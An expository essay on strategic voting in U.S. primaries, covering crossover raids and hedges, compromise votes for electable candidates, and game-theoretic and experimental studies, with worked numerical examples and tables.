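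Where one party dominates, the other party's supporters have an even stronger reason to cross over. If their own party's nominees have at most an 8% chance of winning, the choice among those nominees can hardly be worth more than 0.08 to them. Suppose their nominee has a 5% chance against M and an 8% chance against E. Nominating M is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 to them and nominating E is worth 0.08, so the choice between M and E is worth 0.35. *The dynamics of hidden partisanship and crossover voting in semi closed primaries* found behaviour that fits this reasoning. Unaffiliated voters in semi-closed states tended to vote in the stronger party's primary, including Democrats in Republican states and Republicans in Democratic ones.

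An expected gain of two millionths of the difference in value between a favourite and an extremist would hardly justify a trip to the polling station for someone who considered only their own interests. Gelman, Edlin and Kaplan argue that voting in a close, important election can still be rational for people who care about others. A larger electorate makes a pivotal vote less likely, but more people benefit from a better result. The time and effort of the trip affect whether to vote at all, but not which primary to choose if both take place on the same day at the same polling station.

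### Errors in the estimates

If a vote is pivotal, an error in *p_E* changes the expected value of a raid by the same amount. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the voter estimates *p_E* at 0.75. They expect a pivotal vote to gain them 0.05, but if the true figure is 0.65, they should expect to lose 0.05.

Even if voters' estimates of *p_E* are right on average, those who raid will tend to have overestimated it, because a high estimate persuades them to raid. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) explains that the winner bids too much because they fail to consider that they had the most optimistic information.

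Wishful thinking also makes raids look better than they are. Suppose a voter's own nominee has a true chance of 40% against M and 60% against E. The threshold is 0.64, so the voter should hedge. A voter who adds 15 points to both chances gets 55% and 75%, which raises the threshold to 0.73, and therefore raids. *The Political Behavior of Elites and Voters in U.S. Primary Elections* reports six survey experiments in which primary voters used information about electability as another reason to support the candidate they already preferred. Voters who handle evidence this way may judge both probabilities poorly.

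### A shift that helps every nominee of a party

A recession or a scandal can help all of one party's possible nominees at once. Owen and Grofman represent such events as a random movement of the median voter, the person with half the electorate on each side. The movement follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means a more volatile electorate. The candidate closer to the median after the movement wins.

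Put the voter's own nominee at 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1, M at 0.65 and E at 0.75, and keep M's value to the voter at 0.4. Owen and Grofman's formula for the chance of winning gives these results:

| Expected median | σ | Chance against M | Chance needed against E | Chance against E | Better vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | raid |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 | hedge |
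| 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.42 | hedge |

In the second row, the electorate is more volatile, so an unexpected swing is more likely to elect E, even though E is as far from the centre as before. In the third row, the electorate has moved towards the rival party. Nominating E would still raise the chance that the voter's own party wins by about 30 points, but the raid is a mistake because the rival party would probably win with either candidate.

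A voter who raids the other party's primary cannot undo that vote if conditions change before the general election. The voter therefore needs to average the raid's value over the conditions that might hold then, which primary-day polls may predict poorly.

### What a tie would reveal about other voters

A vote in the rival primary is pivotal only if M and E would be tied without it. The voter should therefore estimate *p_M* and *p_E* assuming a tie, which may give different values from their estimates before the vote. Ord makes a similar adjustment for elections with constituencies, calculating the chance that a constituency decides the national result on the assumption that the constituency itself is tied.

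Suppose the nominee of the voter's own party would beat E 90% of the time if E is weak and 60% of the time if E is strong. If E is equally likely to be weak or strong, *p_E* is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.70. But suppose a tie with M is three times as likely if E is strong. Given a tie, the chance that E is strong is 75%, and *p_E* falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675. This is below 0.70, so the voter should hedge if *p_M* stays at 0.5. The adjustment goes the other way if everyone had expected E to win the primary easily, since a tie would then suggest that E is weaker than people thought.

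People find this reasoning difficult. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* discusses an experiment in which people voted alongside computers, knowing the rule the computers followed but not the computers' votes. The participants did not account for what being pivotal implied about those votes.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, showed that indifferent voters with less information may strictly prefer to abstain in a two-candidate election, even when voting is no burden, because they might overturn the choice of people who know more. The argument applies only partly to crossover voting. A Democrat has no reason to defer to Republicans about which nominee would be better for Democrats, but may reasonably leave the choice to other Democrats who have crossed over and know the candidates better.

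### The sum for an organiser

When an organiser moves only a few votes, each has roughly the same chance of changing the result as a single voter's. The calculation changes when there are enough votes to decide the contest. In the ten-point example, a mistaken raider with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being pivotal has an expected loss of 0.000002. An organiser who makes the same mistake and is certain to get E the nomination loses the full 0.10. But the organiser learns less from being decisive than a single voter does, because a large bloc can overturn many different margins, so its success does not imply an exact tie.

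An organiser can also try to change candidates' general-election chances directly. In February 2008 the radio host Rush Limbaugh launched "Operation Chaos", which urged McCain's supporters to vote for Clinton to prolong the Democratic contest and damage Obama. Such a campaign could improve McCain's chance against Obama even if Obama still won the nomination. Hillygus and Treul note that other scholars doubt Limbaugh's influence, because crossover voting had begun to rise before his appeal.

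Organisers who bring people to the polls do not control how they vote. *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* describes a turnout campaign that Cohen and Markovits tested with a political action committee before New Hampshire's 2024 Republican presidential primary. The experiment randomly assigned a specialised get-out-the-vote message among 83,800 undeclared voters whom a statistical model had marked as likely Democratic supporters. According to *Nudging Democrats to Cross Over*, a summary of the study, the message raised turnout in the Republican primary by 1.6 percentage points and lowered turnout in the Democratic one by 0.5 points. A Democratic-leaning voter's ballot in the Republican primary had a 78% to 95% chance of going to the relatively moderate candidate.

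For every 10,000 people who received the message, these figures imply 160 more Republican primary votes and 50 fewer Democratic ones. If the extra votes split as the other crossover votes did, the moderate's margin over the rest of the field improved by about 90 to 144 votes. An organiser has to weigh that gain against the 50 lost Democratic primary votes and any response from Republicans who notice the campaign.

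## Voting for the candidate of one's own party who can win

Party members can cast a compromise vote even in a closed primary, because they are voting in their own party's primary. The candidates' policies were fixed in the last section's calculation, but in practice candidates choose what to promise. They may promise different things if they expect primary voters to look ahead to the general election than if they expect sincere votes.

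### A model with one primary and a known opponent

*Candidate strategies in primaries and general elections with candidates of heterogeneous quality* (Hummel, 2013) studies candidates who must win a primary before competing in the general election. *A Model of Two-stage Electoral Competition with Strategic Voters* (Takayama) analyzes a simpler case in which only one party holds a primary and the winner faces an incumbent. Each politician has a policy and a quality. Quality, which economists call valence, is whatever all voters value regardless of their politics, such as competence.

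The election has three steps:

1. Two challengers each promise a policy, which is a point on a line from 0 to 1. They choose at the same time.
2. Their party's voters pick one of them as the nominee.
3. The nominee faces the incumbent in the general election, with the same promise as before.

Takayama calls the ban on changing promises the "no Etch A Sketch" assumption. In 2012 an aide to Mitt Romney said that Romney's move from the primary to the general election was like resetting that drawing toy.

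A voter's utility is the winner's quality minus the distance between the winner's policy and the voter's own position. Voters know every candidate's quality and policy promise, but they know only how likely the median voter of the general electorate is to hold each position.

This example uses Takayama's formulas with illustrative numbers. The incumbent has quality 0.2 and policy 0.2. Challenger H has quality 0.1 and challenger L has quality 0. The median voter in the challengers' party is at 0.8, and the general-election median voter is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. All the party's voters are to the right of 0.6, so they prefer either challenger at 0.8 to the incumbent, and nobody in the primary wants the party to lose.

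The nominee wins if the general median lies to the right of a cut-off:

cut-off = (nominee's policy + incumbent's policy + incumbent's quality − nominee's quality) / 2

If L is nominated with a promise of 0.8, the cut-off is 0.6 and L wins a third of the time. The table shows what several possible nominees are worth to the party's median voter, for whom the incumbent is worth −0.4. The last column gives each nominee's gain over the incumbent multiplied by the nominee's chance of winning.

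| Nominee and promise | Worth in office | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.133 |
| H at 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.208 |
| H at 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| H at 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.133 |
| H at 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

L's best promise is 0.8. Moving to 0.7 would raise L's chance of winning to 0.42 but reduce the party median's expected gain to 0.125. Because H has an advantage in quality, H can move towards the centre to improve the chance of winning the general election, until the party median is no better off with H than with L. That happens at 0.5. The party median would prefer L in office, but H is twice as likely to win, which exactly offsets that preference. Takayama resolves such ties in H's favour, and a promise by H slightly above 0.5 would break this one.

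Voting for H is therefore a compromise, which party voters will make only if H does not moderate too far. If H and L had the same quality, both would promise 0.8, because the party's median voter would lose more from moderation than they gained from the extra victories. These voters accept moderation from a better candidate, though they would rather that candidate promised 0.8. They would prefer moderation if the median voter in the general election were more likely to be near the incumbent than near the party, because a nominee at 0.8 would then lose too often.

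### The same primary with sincere voters

Sincere voters compare only what the challengers would be worth in office. H then has to match L's 0 and can move no further than 0.7, which gives the party a 50% chance of winning instead of 67%. If H misjudged the voters and promised 0.5, L would win the nomination and the party's chance would fall to 33%.

Looking ahead helps the party win, but in this example the party's median voter has a lower expected gain when everyone looks ahead (0.133) than when everyone votes sincerely (0.200). Once the promises are fixed, no voter can do better than to take electability into account. But H expects this and makes a promise that the party likes less. The voters would be better off if they could convince H that they would vote sincerely.

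L loses the primary in both cases but still affects what H promises. If L did not run, H could promise little more than 0.3 and win about 83% of the time, but the party median would be hardly better off than under the incumbent. *Primaries, Strategic Voters and Heterogeneous Valences* (Carrasco Novoa, Takayama and colleagues, 2020) finds that a weaker candidate who cares enough about policy will enter a primary for this reason, even though this lowers the party's chance of winning.

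Their paper extends Hummel's model, in which both parties hold primaries. If the candidates do not differ too much in quality, the better candidate in each party again makes the promise most likely to win the general election that still just beats the weaker candidate in the primary. A candidate who is much better than all the others can be certain of winning both the primary and the general election. The two nominees' promises move closer together when a better candidate's advantage grows, and further apart when the weaker candidates improve or public opinion becomes more diverse.

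Sincere and forward-looking primary voters also lead to different predictions about how candidates respond to a stronger opponent. In Adams and Merrill's 2008 model, which has sincere primary voters, candidates move towards the centre when the other party's candidates improve. Carrasco Novoa and colleagues found that candidates move towards their own party when voters are forward-looking. In the example, raising the incumbent's quality from 0.2 to 0.25 also moves H towards the party, from 0.5 to about 0.52. H's extra quality is worth less to the party if H is less likely to take office, so H has less to offer in exchange for a position nearer the centre. Takayama listed the opposite prediction for the case with one primary, but it does not hold when every position of the general-election median is equally likely.

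A model with forward-looking voters may also have no equilibrium, because a better candidate may keep copying a weaker opponent's policy while the opponent keeps moving away. *Electoral competition with primaries and quality asymmetries* presents a model with sincere voters that always has an equilibrium. Carrasco Novoa and colleagues found that their model, with forward-looking voters, sometimes has none. A primary can stop this cycle, because the better candidate would lose the nomination by following the opponent too far.

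### How often a party nominates the wrong candidate

In Takayama's model, the party nominates the challenger with the better chance because its voters know the odds and vote accordingly. In *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*, Pierczyński and Szufa (2024) examine what happens when voters simply follow their rankings. They begin with an invented election in which Alice and Adam belong to Party A and Bob is Party B's only candidate.

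| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Adam | Alice | Bob |
| 5% | Alice | Bob | Adam |
| 43% | Bob | Alice | Adam |
| 6% | Bob | Adam | Alice |

In the general election, Alice would beat Bob by 51% to 49%, but Adam would lose to him by 46% to 54%. Party A's supporters nominate Adam by 46 to 5. Alice would win the nomination only if about 45% of Adam's supporters cast compromise votes for her. If the whole electorate voted in Party A's primary, Adam would still win, but only by 52 to 48, and compromise votes from about one in 20 of his supporters would be enough to nominate Alice.

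Pierczyński and Szufa then simulated elections with ten candidates, 101 voters and two alliances (their term for parties or similar groups). They counted how often an alliance lost with its primary winner when another of its candidates would have won. In separate primaries, only an alliance's own supporters chose its nominee. In joint primaries, every voter helped choose both nominees. They ran the simulations under plurality and under maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. In most simulations, voters and candidates had random positions on one, two or three issues, and voters preferred the candidates closest to them. In the others, the voters' rankings and the alliances were entirely random.

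| Primary and voting rule | Random rankings | Three issues | Two issues | One issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, plurality | 49.3% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 55.6% |
| Separate, maximin | 40.2% | 11.3% | 17.7% | 67.1% |
| Joint, plurality | 45.6% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Joint, maximin | 35.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

With two finalists, plurality and maximin both amount to a simple majority in the general election, so they differ only in the primaries. When there are two issues, switching from plurality to maximin halves the error rate in separate primaries, and letting everyone vote reduces it by slightly more. The Schulze method, another rule based on head-to-head contests, performs almost exactly like maximin.

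The one-issue results for separate primaries deserve less weight. Under plurality the rate is 31.4% with eight candidates, 55.6% with ten and 35.4% with twelve, but chance should move a rate based on 1,000 independent elections by only two or three points. The two-issue rates rise more steadily, from 28.3% to 37.5% to 44.6%, which makes sense because a larger field gives a party more chances to overlook a winner.

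These figures come from artificial electorates, so they do not show how often real parties make this mistake. They also count every lost election that another candidate would have won, even if many of the party's supporters would not have thought that candidate worth the compromise. Even with these mistakes, primaries can be better than no primaries. In the two-issue elections, the average voter preferred the winner to 5.5 of the other nine candidates when the alliances held separate plurality primaries, compared with 5.2 when all ten candidates ran on one plurality ballot.

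### What voters did in 1988 and 2024

The best-known early evidence comes from *"Sophisticated" Voting in the 1988 Presidential Primaries* (Abramson, Aldrich and colleagues, 1992). The paper compares each respondent's vote with their ranking of the party's candidates, using a survey conducted around Super Tuesday, when many states vote at once. According to Hillygus and Treul, at least 13% of respondents in each party appeared to have voted strategically.

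Abramson and colleagues asked about candidates' chances of winning the nomination, which political scientists call viability, rather than their chances of winning the general election, or electability. This figure therefore does not measure compromise votes as defined here. The study shows that some primary voters try not to waste their votes, but not that they give up a viable favourite for someone more likely to beat the other party.

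Hayley Cohen tested whether electability affects primary voters' choices in *Primary Concerns*, the first chapter of *The Political Behavior of Elites and Voters in U.S. Primary Elections*. In six survey experiments, she told primary voters in both parties which candidate had the best chance of winning the general election. Some of the experiments took place in six competitive Senate and House primaries in 2024. On average, the information increased support for the more electable candidate, as a model of strategic voting would predict.

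The average was misleading because the whole increase came from voters who had already thought that candidate the more electable. Their support rose by a very large amount, while voters who had thought otherwise became less likely to support the candidate. For example, support might rise by 20 points among the 60% of voters who hear what they already believed and fall by 5 points among the 40% who hear the opposite. Overall support would then rise by 10 points, even though nobody had switched to a candidate because they learned that the candidate was stronger.

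An average effect in other experiments could hide the same split. For example, Rickershauser and Aldrich (2007), in *"It's the electability, stupid" − or maybe not?*, found that both policy and electability affected how people judged candidates for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. To distinguish strategic voting from confirmation, a researcher has to know what voters believed before they received the information.

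### Why voters might not follow the forecasts

Voters seem to consider electability. Cohen's respondents reacted to the information about it, although many reacted in the wrong direction. Most voters also have opinions about which candidates are more electable. In *Information and Perceptions of Electability in Primary Elections*, Anderson, Burden and colleagues (2024) surveyed voters before competitive Senate and governor primaries in four states in 2022. Respondents who made accurate forecasts had a better chance of winning a donation to a university of their choice. Among those who received no extra information, only 12% rated all the candidates as equally electable. The median respondent thought the strongest candidate was 30 percentage points more likely to win than the weakest.

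Another possibility is that voters care about electability but misjudge it. Hassell and Visalvanich (2024), in *Perceptions of Electability*, found that for many people, arguments about electability reflect their own ideological preferences. A voter who thinks the candidate they like best is also the strongest sees no need to compromise. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, partisans' forecasts depended more on which candidates they thought had raised the most money than on which they thought were moderate.

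Voters can find it hard to forecast which candidates would win the general election. Before Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, supporters of Haley Stevens argued that Abdul El-Sayed's past positions would drive away moderate and independent voters. An opinion article in The New Republic countered that the Democrats would very likely win whoever they nominated, and that few voters now choose centrists because of their policies. Some of El-Sayed's supporters should have considered a compromise vote if Stevens's supporters were right, but Democrats had no reason to vote for anyone but their favourite if the article was right.

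Misjudgement alone does not explain Cohen's results. Voters who had merely misjudged which candidate was more electable should have moved towards that candidate when they learned who it was, and voters who distrusted the information should not have moved at all.

Voters may care about more than winning, and the compromise condition often justifies their doing so. In the example from Takayama's model, the party median would rather nominate L at 0.8 than H at 0.4, even though H would be more than twice as likely to win.

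Strong preferences can explain why voters do not switch to a compromise candidate when they learn that the candidate is more likely to win, but cannot easily explain why voters would turn away from that candidate. Only those who prefer the other party's nominee to the compromise candidate have reason to turn away, and they are probably too few to account for the backlash in Cohen's experiments.

Cohen suggests two other explanations for future research to test. Voters may start from the candidate they like and reject evidence that does not suit them, or they may learn that their favourite is behind and try to improve that candidate's chances. Asking voters about electability again after they have seen the evidence would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first implies that their forecasts stay the same.

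Anderson and colleagues measured both forecasts and voting intentions after giving voters information about candidates. Republicans who learned that a candidate had raised more money rated that candidate's chance of winning about nine points higher. Democrats similarly gave a candidate a higher chance when they learned that the candidate was more moderate, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. (The abstract of the 2025 journal version lists fundraising as the most important factor, mainly because of Republicans.) Neither kind of information had a clear effect on how people intended to vote.

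This is only weak evidence against strategic voting. Many respondents already knew the facts, so hearing that a candidate had raised more money rather than less changed the average Republican's forecast by only about three points. Under the compromise condition, such a small change should affect only voters who were already nearly indifferent between two candidates. The survey also took place shortly before the primaries, when many people had probably made up their minds.

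In at least one case, stronger evidence about electability has changed voting intentions. *Pragmatic bias impedes women's access to political leadership* reports three experiments in which Democratic primary voters learned that women do as well as men in American general elections. They became more willing to vote for women presidential candidates, mainly because they now thought those candidates were more likely to win. Correcting beliefs about how many Americans said they were ready for a woman president had not had this effect.

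These findings may be compatible with Cohen's. Some voters may have preferred a woman all along but planned to compromise by voting for a man, because they expected other people not to support her. The evidence would then have let them return to their favourite, which is easier than abandoning a favourite. If so, voters do sometimes compromise for the sake of electability, and they can do so because of a mistaken forecast.

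Cohen's dissertation also suggests that voters may be more willing to act strategically outside their own party. No one in her New Hampshire experiment with Markovits had to abandon a favourite in their own party's primary.

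## Voting in the rival party's primary: insurance, sabotage and the reply of its members

A voter whose own party has settled on a nominee can vote in the rival party's primary without abandoning a favourite. But most of the other voters in that primary want a different result, and they too may vote with the general election in mind. The expected-utility calculation held their votes fixed, but in two game-theoretic models of crossover voting they can respond. One model has a single open primary, and the other has open primaries in both parties at once.

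### One open primary and three kinds of electorate

Chen and Yang (2002), in *Strategic Voting in Open Primaries*, argue that letting outsiders vote in a party's primary can produce a more extreme nominee than keeping them out, if the outsiders vote strategically. Supporters of open primaries hope instead that outsiders will bring moderate votes. In the model, as summarised by Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, voters and candidates have positions on a left-right line, and party A holds a primary open to party B's voters before a general election. Chen and Yang compare three cases: everyone votes sincerely, only party B's voters are strategic, or everyone is strategic.

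An example with invented numbers shows how the cases differ. On a line from 0 to 10, party A chooses between a moderate, M, at 6 and an extremist, E, at 8. Party B has already chosen N, at 3. General-election voters are spread evenly along the line, so the median is at 5 and the nominee closer to 5 wins. N would lose to M but beat E.

One hundred members of party A vote in its primary. They are spread evenly from 5 to 10, so 60 are closer to E and 40 are closer to M. The outsiders who cross over are all to the left of 4.5 and like N best, then M, then E. Strategic voters know all of this.

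- If everyone is sincere, the outsiders vote for M, who wins the nomination if more than 20 of them cross over.
- If only the outsiders are strategic, they raid by voting for E. E wins the nomination however many cross over, and N wins the general election.
- If everyone is strategic, party A's members foresee that E would lose to N. They all prefer M to N, so they all vote for M, who wins the nomination if fewer than 100 outsiders raid.

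The table shows who takes office. The number in brackets is the winner's average distance from general-election voters, so a lower number means higher social welfare.

| Outsiders who cross over | Everyone sincere | Only outsiders strategic | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | N (2.9) | N (2.9) | M (2.6) |
| 50 | M (2.6) | N (2.9) | M (2.6) |
| 120 | M (2.6) | N (2.9) | N (2.9) |

If 10 and 50 outsiders are equally likely, the average distance is 2.75 when everyone is sincere, 2.9 when only the outsiders are strategic and 2.6 when everyone is strategic. Ianovski and colleagues report the same order from Chen and Yang's model. Welfare in that model is lowest when only the outsiders are strategic and highest when everyone is, because party A's voters counter the raid by turning to a more moderate candidate.

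The order does not always hold. If the example has 120 outsiders, even a united party A cannot stop the raid, and everyone would do better on average if all voted sincerely. Chen and Yang conclude only that strategic voting can sometimes improve social welfare.

Research on elections without primaries also suggests that strategic voting can improve outcomes under plurality rule. Ianovski and colleagues simulated small electorates with one strategic voter and found that plurality was one of the few rules under which that voter consistently raised welfare, although plurality remained the worst rule overall. They also describe simulations by Lehtinen in which many voters were strategic, and plurality's chance of electing the candidate with the highest total utility rose from about 35% to as much as 95%. Lehtinen's voters were more willing to abandon a favourite if they liked another candidate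 nearly as much, so their votes reflected how strongly they felt as well as whom they liked best.

### Party size, turnout and the share of raiders

Chen and Yang find that the effect of strategic voting depends on the party's size, nonmember turnout, the candidates' positions and the share of voters who are strategic.

A larger party is harder for outsiders to influence. If party A had 400 primary voters instead of 100, with the same split between E and M, it would take more than 80 sincere outsiders to nominate M and more than 400 raiders to defeat a united party. Higher turnout among outsiders helps M if they vote sincerely and E if they raid.

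Raiders can succeed even if most crossover voters are sincere. Suppose 50 outsiders cross over and party A's members are sincere. If all the outsiders are sincere too, M wins by 90 to 60. Each outsider who raids votes for E instead of M, which cuts M's lead by two. Sixteen raiders, fewer than a third of the outsiders, are enough for E to win by 76 to 74.

In this example E would also win a closed primary, by 60 to 40. If the members had favoured M by 55 to 45, a closed primary would nominate M, but an open one with 11 raiders would nominate E. Chen and Yang warn about this case, in which opening the primary makes the nominee more extreme.

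A party could avoid this by holding a semi-closed primary, which admits unaffiliated voters but not the rival party's members. Gerber and Morton (1998) found that states with semi-closed primaries had the most moderate representatives. This fits the model, although those states may differ from others in more than their primary rules. In the laboratory elections in Cherry and Kroll's *Crashing the Party* (2003), more people voted strategically under more open rules, but the winners were not necessarily more moderate.

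### How a raid can unite the party it targets

If party A has only two candidates, M and E, its members should vote for M whether or not anyone raids, because E would lose to N. A raid gives them a new reason to change their votes when the party has more than one candidate who could win the general election.

Suppose a third candidate, P, joins the primary at 6.5. P would also beat N. Of the members, 35 like M best, 38 like P best and 27 like E best. P wins a closed primary if they vote sincerely. Now suppose 30 outsiders cross over, with 10 voting sincerely for M and 20 raiding.

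| | M | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, voting sincerely | 35 | 38 | 27 |
| Outsiders | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 38 | 47 |

E now leads the primary, so party A is about to lose a general election that two of its candidates could win. If three of P's supporters switch to M, M wins the nomination by 48 to 47. M's supporters could give P the nomination instead, but ten of them would have to switch. The outsiders who voted sincerely have made M easier for the party to unite behind, although M came second among its members.

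Chen and Yang point out that the members' reply to a raid may coordinate the votes of the party's supporters in this way. The 20 raiders gained nothing, because M would also have won if they had voted for M sincerely. The members who preferred P lost a little, but much less than if N had won.

To counter the raid, members must learn of it or expect it before they vote, and they must agree on whom to support. If three of P's supporters switch to M while ten of M's switch to P, M has 38 votes, P has 45 and E wins with 47.

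### Two open primaries and an unknown number of voters

Seok-ju Cho and Insun Kang's *Open primaries and crossover voting* models primaries in which supporters of either party can cross over. The two parties hold simultaneous primaries with two candidates each. Every voter chooses one of the four candidates without knowing how many others will vote in each primary. The two winners then compete in a general election whose result is uncertain.

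The model is a Poisson game, in which the number of voters is random and follows a Poisson distribution with an average that everyone knows. If the average is 10,000, the actual number will usually be within about 200 of it. The economist Roger Myerson developed these games. *Group Incentives and Rational Voting* (Smith, Bueno de Mesquita and LaGatta, 2011) explains why they make pivotal votes easier to analyse.

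In a Poisson game, a voter learns nothing about turnout from being a voter. Their estimate of how many other people will vote is the same as an outside observer's estimate of total turnout. The candidates' vote totals are also independent of each other, so knowing M's total doesn't help predict E's. In an electorate of known size where everyone votes, by contrast, more votes for M would mean fewer for someone else.

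The chance of casting a pivotal vote, π, then depends only on how many votes each of the two candidates can expect. Let λ be the expected vote for the voter's candidate and γ the expected vote for the opponent. If the two are fairly close and a coin toss settles ties, the formula that Smith and colleagues give is approximately:

π ≈ 0.28 × e^(−(√λ − √γ)²) / √λ

The table applies it to a vote for the candidate who is level or behind.

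| Expected votes | Chance that one vote is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1 in 79 |
| 480 and 520 | 1 in 173 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 1 in 251 |
| 4,800 and 5,200 | 1 in 734,000 |

In an even contest, a tenfold increase in the electorate makes a pivotal vote about three times less likely. When one candidate is expected to win by four percentage points, the same increase makes it more than 4,000 times less likely. In *Large Poisson Games*, Myerson (1997) proved the magnitude theorem, a general result about how fast such probabilities fall as the expected number of players grows.

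This makes a voter's choice of primary very sensitive to which contest they expect to be closer. Suppose a voter expects the rival party's candidates to get 5,000 votes each, and their own party's candidates to get 4,800 and 5,200. The voter should cross over unless they care more than roughly 2,900 times as much about their own party's contest. With a tenth as many voters in each primary, that threshold falls to about twice as much.

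If everyone reasoned this way, the chance of casting a pivotal vote would change. Suppose nine-tenths of the voters left the less close primary, so that its candidates could expect 480 and 520 votes. A vote there would then have a 1 in 173 chance of being pivotal, and many of those who had left would want to return. In equilibrium, the turnout voters expect in each primary must match the turnout their choices produce. A single voter's calculation cannot ensure this because it takes turnout as given.

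Real voters are unlikely to be so sensitive. Like the older models that Ord discusses, this one assumes that voters know each candidate's expected share of the vote, which makes a tie in a slightly uneven contest look far too unlikely. Voters may not calculate π at all. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, consider people who feel that their vote matters whenever a contest looks close, however many others are voting. They also cite a large field experiment in which people substantially overestimated the chance of a narrow margin. Such voters might cross over on hearing that the rival primary is close, even if a smaller contest in their own party would give them more influence.

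### When voters hedge and when they raid

Cho and Kang show that hedging and raiding in equilibrium depend critically on the candidates' positions and on uncertainty about the general election.

Suppose M, E and N are again at 6, 8 and 3, but the position of the median general-election voter is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation σ. For an outsider at or to the left of 3, the winner is 3 units further away if M takes office instead of N, and 5 units further away if E does. The outsider should therefore support whichever of M and E has the lower expected loss, which is the candidate's chance of winning the general election multiplied by the extra distance.

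| σ | Expected loss from M at 6 | From E at 8 | Vote if E is at 8 | From E at 10 | Vote if E is at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 1.54 | raid | 0.47 | raid |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.01 | hedge | 1.59 | raid |
| 4 | 1.65 | 2.25 | hedge | 2.48 | hedge |

As in the earlier example of a volatile electorate, more uncertainty favours a hedge. A more extreme E would be worse in office but is also less likely to win, so the effect of E's position depends on σ. When σ is 2, moving E from 8 to 10 changes the voter's best choice from a hedge to a raid. When σ is 4, the same move makes a raid even worse, because general-election voters no longer punish E's extremism reliably enough.

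When σ is 1 and E is 8, outsiders to the left of about 3.7 should raid. Those between 3.7 and 4.5 only slightly prefer N to M and should hedge, so their votes cancel out some of the votes cast by their own party's raiders.

### Why a good raid invites a reply

A member of party A at or to the right of E gets a general election winner 3 units closer than N if M wins, and 5 units closer if E wins. The expected losses in the table are therefore this member's expected gains. With σ at 1 and E at 8, E is worth 1.54 to the member and M is worth 2.07, so the member should cast a compromise vote for M.

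Whenever this outsider should raid, this member should vote against the raid. The other members have at least as much reason to support M, because they gain less from E or like M better. So in this example, a raid that would benefit any outsider can work only if enough of party A's members fail to look ahead or disagree with the outsiders about who would win.

This exact match depends on every voter's utility falling steadily with distance. A rival voter who finds E's views more alarming than their distance on the line implies has less reason to raid, and a party member who sees M as barely better than N has less reason to compromise. But the two groups' interests usually conflict to some extent, so a raider should ask why the party's own members would not see the danger.

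In Cohen's survey experiments, primary voters who learned that a rival to their favourite was more electable tended to move away from that rival. E's supporters may well do the same, and a raid would then face less resistance than the model with strategic members predicts.

The next table shows what 50 outsiders can achieve with a raid when N is certain to beat E and M is certain to beat N. The winner listed is the person who takes office.

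| Members' sincere preference | What the outsiders do | If members vote sincerely | If members unite behind M |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, by 60 to 40 | stay at home | N wins | M wins |
| E, by 60 to 40 | raid | N wins | M wins |
| M, by 55 to 45 | stay at home | M wins | M wins |
| M, by 55 to 45 | raid | N wins | M wins |

The raid helps only if the members favour M and vote sincerely. If they unite behind M, the raiders gain nothing and have given up their vote in their own party's primary. In the four-voter election, v1 could defeat v4's raid in much the same way by voting for *c*.

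A raid can also hurt the outsiders if party A's members favour E. As long as the members do not think ahead, the outsiders would get N by staying at home. But if reports of a raid alert the members to E's weakness and they unite behind M, the outsiders lose an election they would otherwise have won.

A hedge is less likely to provoke a damaging reply. M's supporters in party A welcome the extra votes, and E's supporters are already voting for E. E's supporters can try to bring more people to the polls, but they cannot defeat the hedge by considering the general election when they vote, because that would only make M more attractive to them.

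### When both sides raid

When both parties hold open primaries, the rival party's supporters can raid in return. Suppose the left party has an extremist at 2 and a moderate at 4, while the right party has a moderate at 6 and an extremist at 8. The median general-election voter is at 5, and a coin toss decides ties. Without crossover votes, both parties would nominate their moderates. Each party's supporters have enough spare votes to make the other party nominate its extremist.

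| | Right does not raid | Right raids |
|---|---|---|
| Left does not raid | 4 and 6 tie | 6 beats 2 |
| Left raids | 4 beats 8 | 2 and 8 tie |

A left-wing voter at 2 does better if the left raids, whatever the right does. Raiding cuts the voter's average distance to the winner from 3 to 2 if the right does not raid, and from 4 to 3 if it does. A voter at 8 has the same incentive. If both sides raid, the average distance for voters at 2 and 8 is 3, the same as if neither side had raided. A voter at 5 is much worse off, since the winner is now 3 units away instead of 1.

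More moderate partisans have reason not to raid. If the right is going to raid, a voter at 4 would be 2 units from the winner if the left does not raid, and an average of 3 units away if it does. This voter would rather lose to the right's moderate than take an even chance between the two extremists.

### Candidates who move or have other strengths

These examples keep the candidates' positions fixed, so E remains a weak opponent for N. Welch (2026) lets candidates in both parties choose their positions and finds that there can be both an equilibrium with four moderate candidates and one with four extreme candidates. If the other three candidates are extreme, the fourth must be too, because a moderate would lose the primary. In Welch's account, this "trap" lasts only while the other party is also extreme enough to keep the general election competitive.

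Raids are especially dangerous in such an election. If N were at 1 instead of 3, E at 8 would be closer to the median than N and would win. M would also beat N, so a successful raid would put E in office instead of M. Voters who remember when N's party nominated moderates may still believe that any extremist in the other party is easy to beat.

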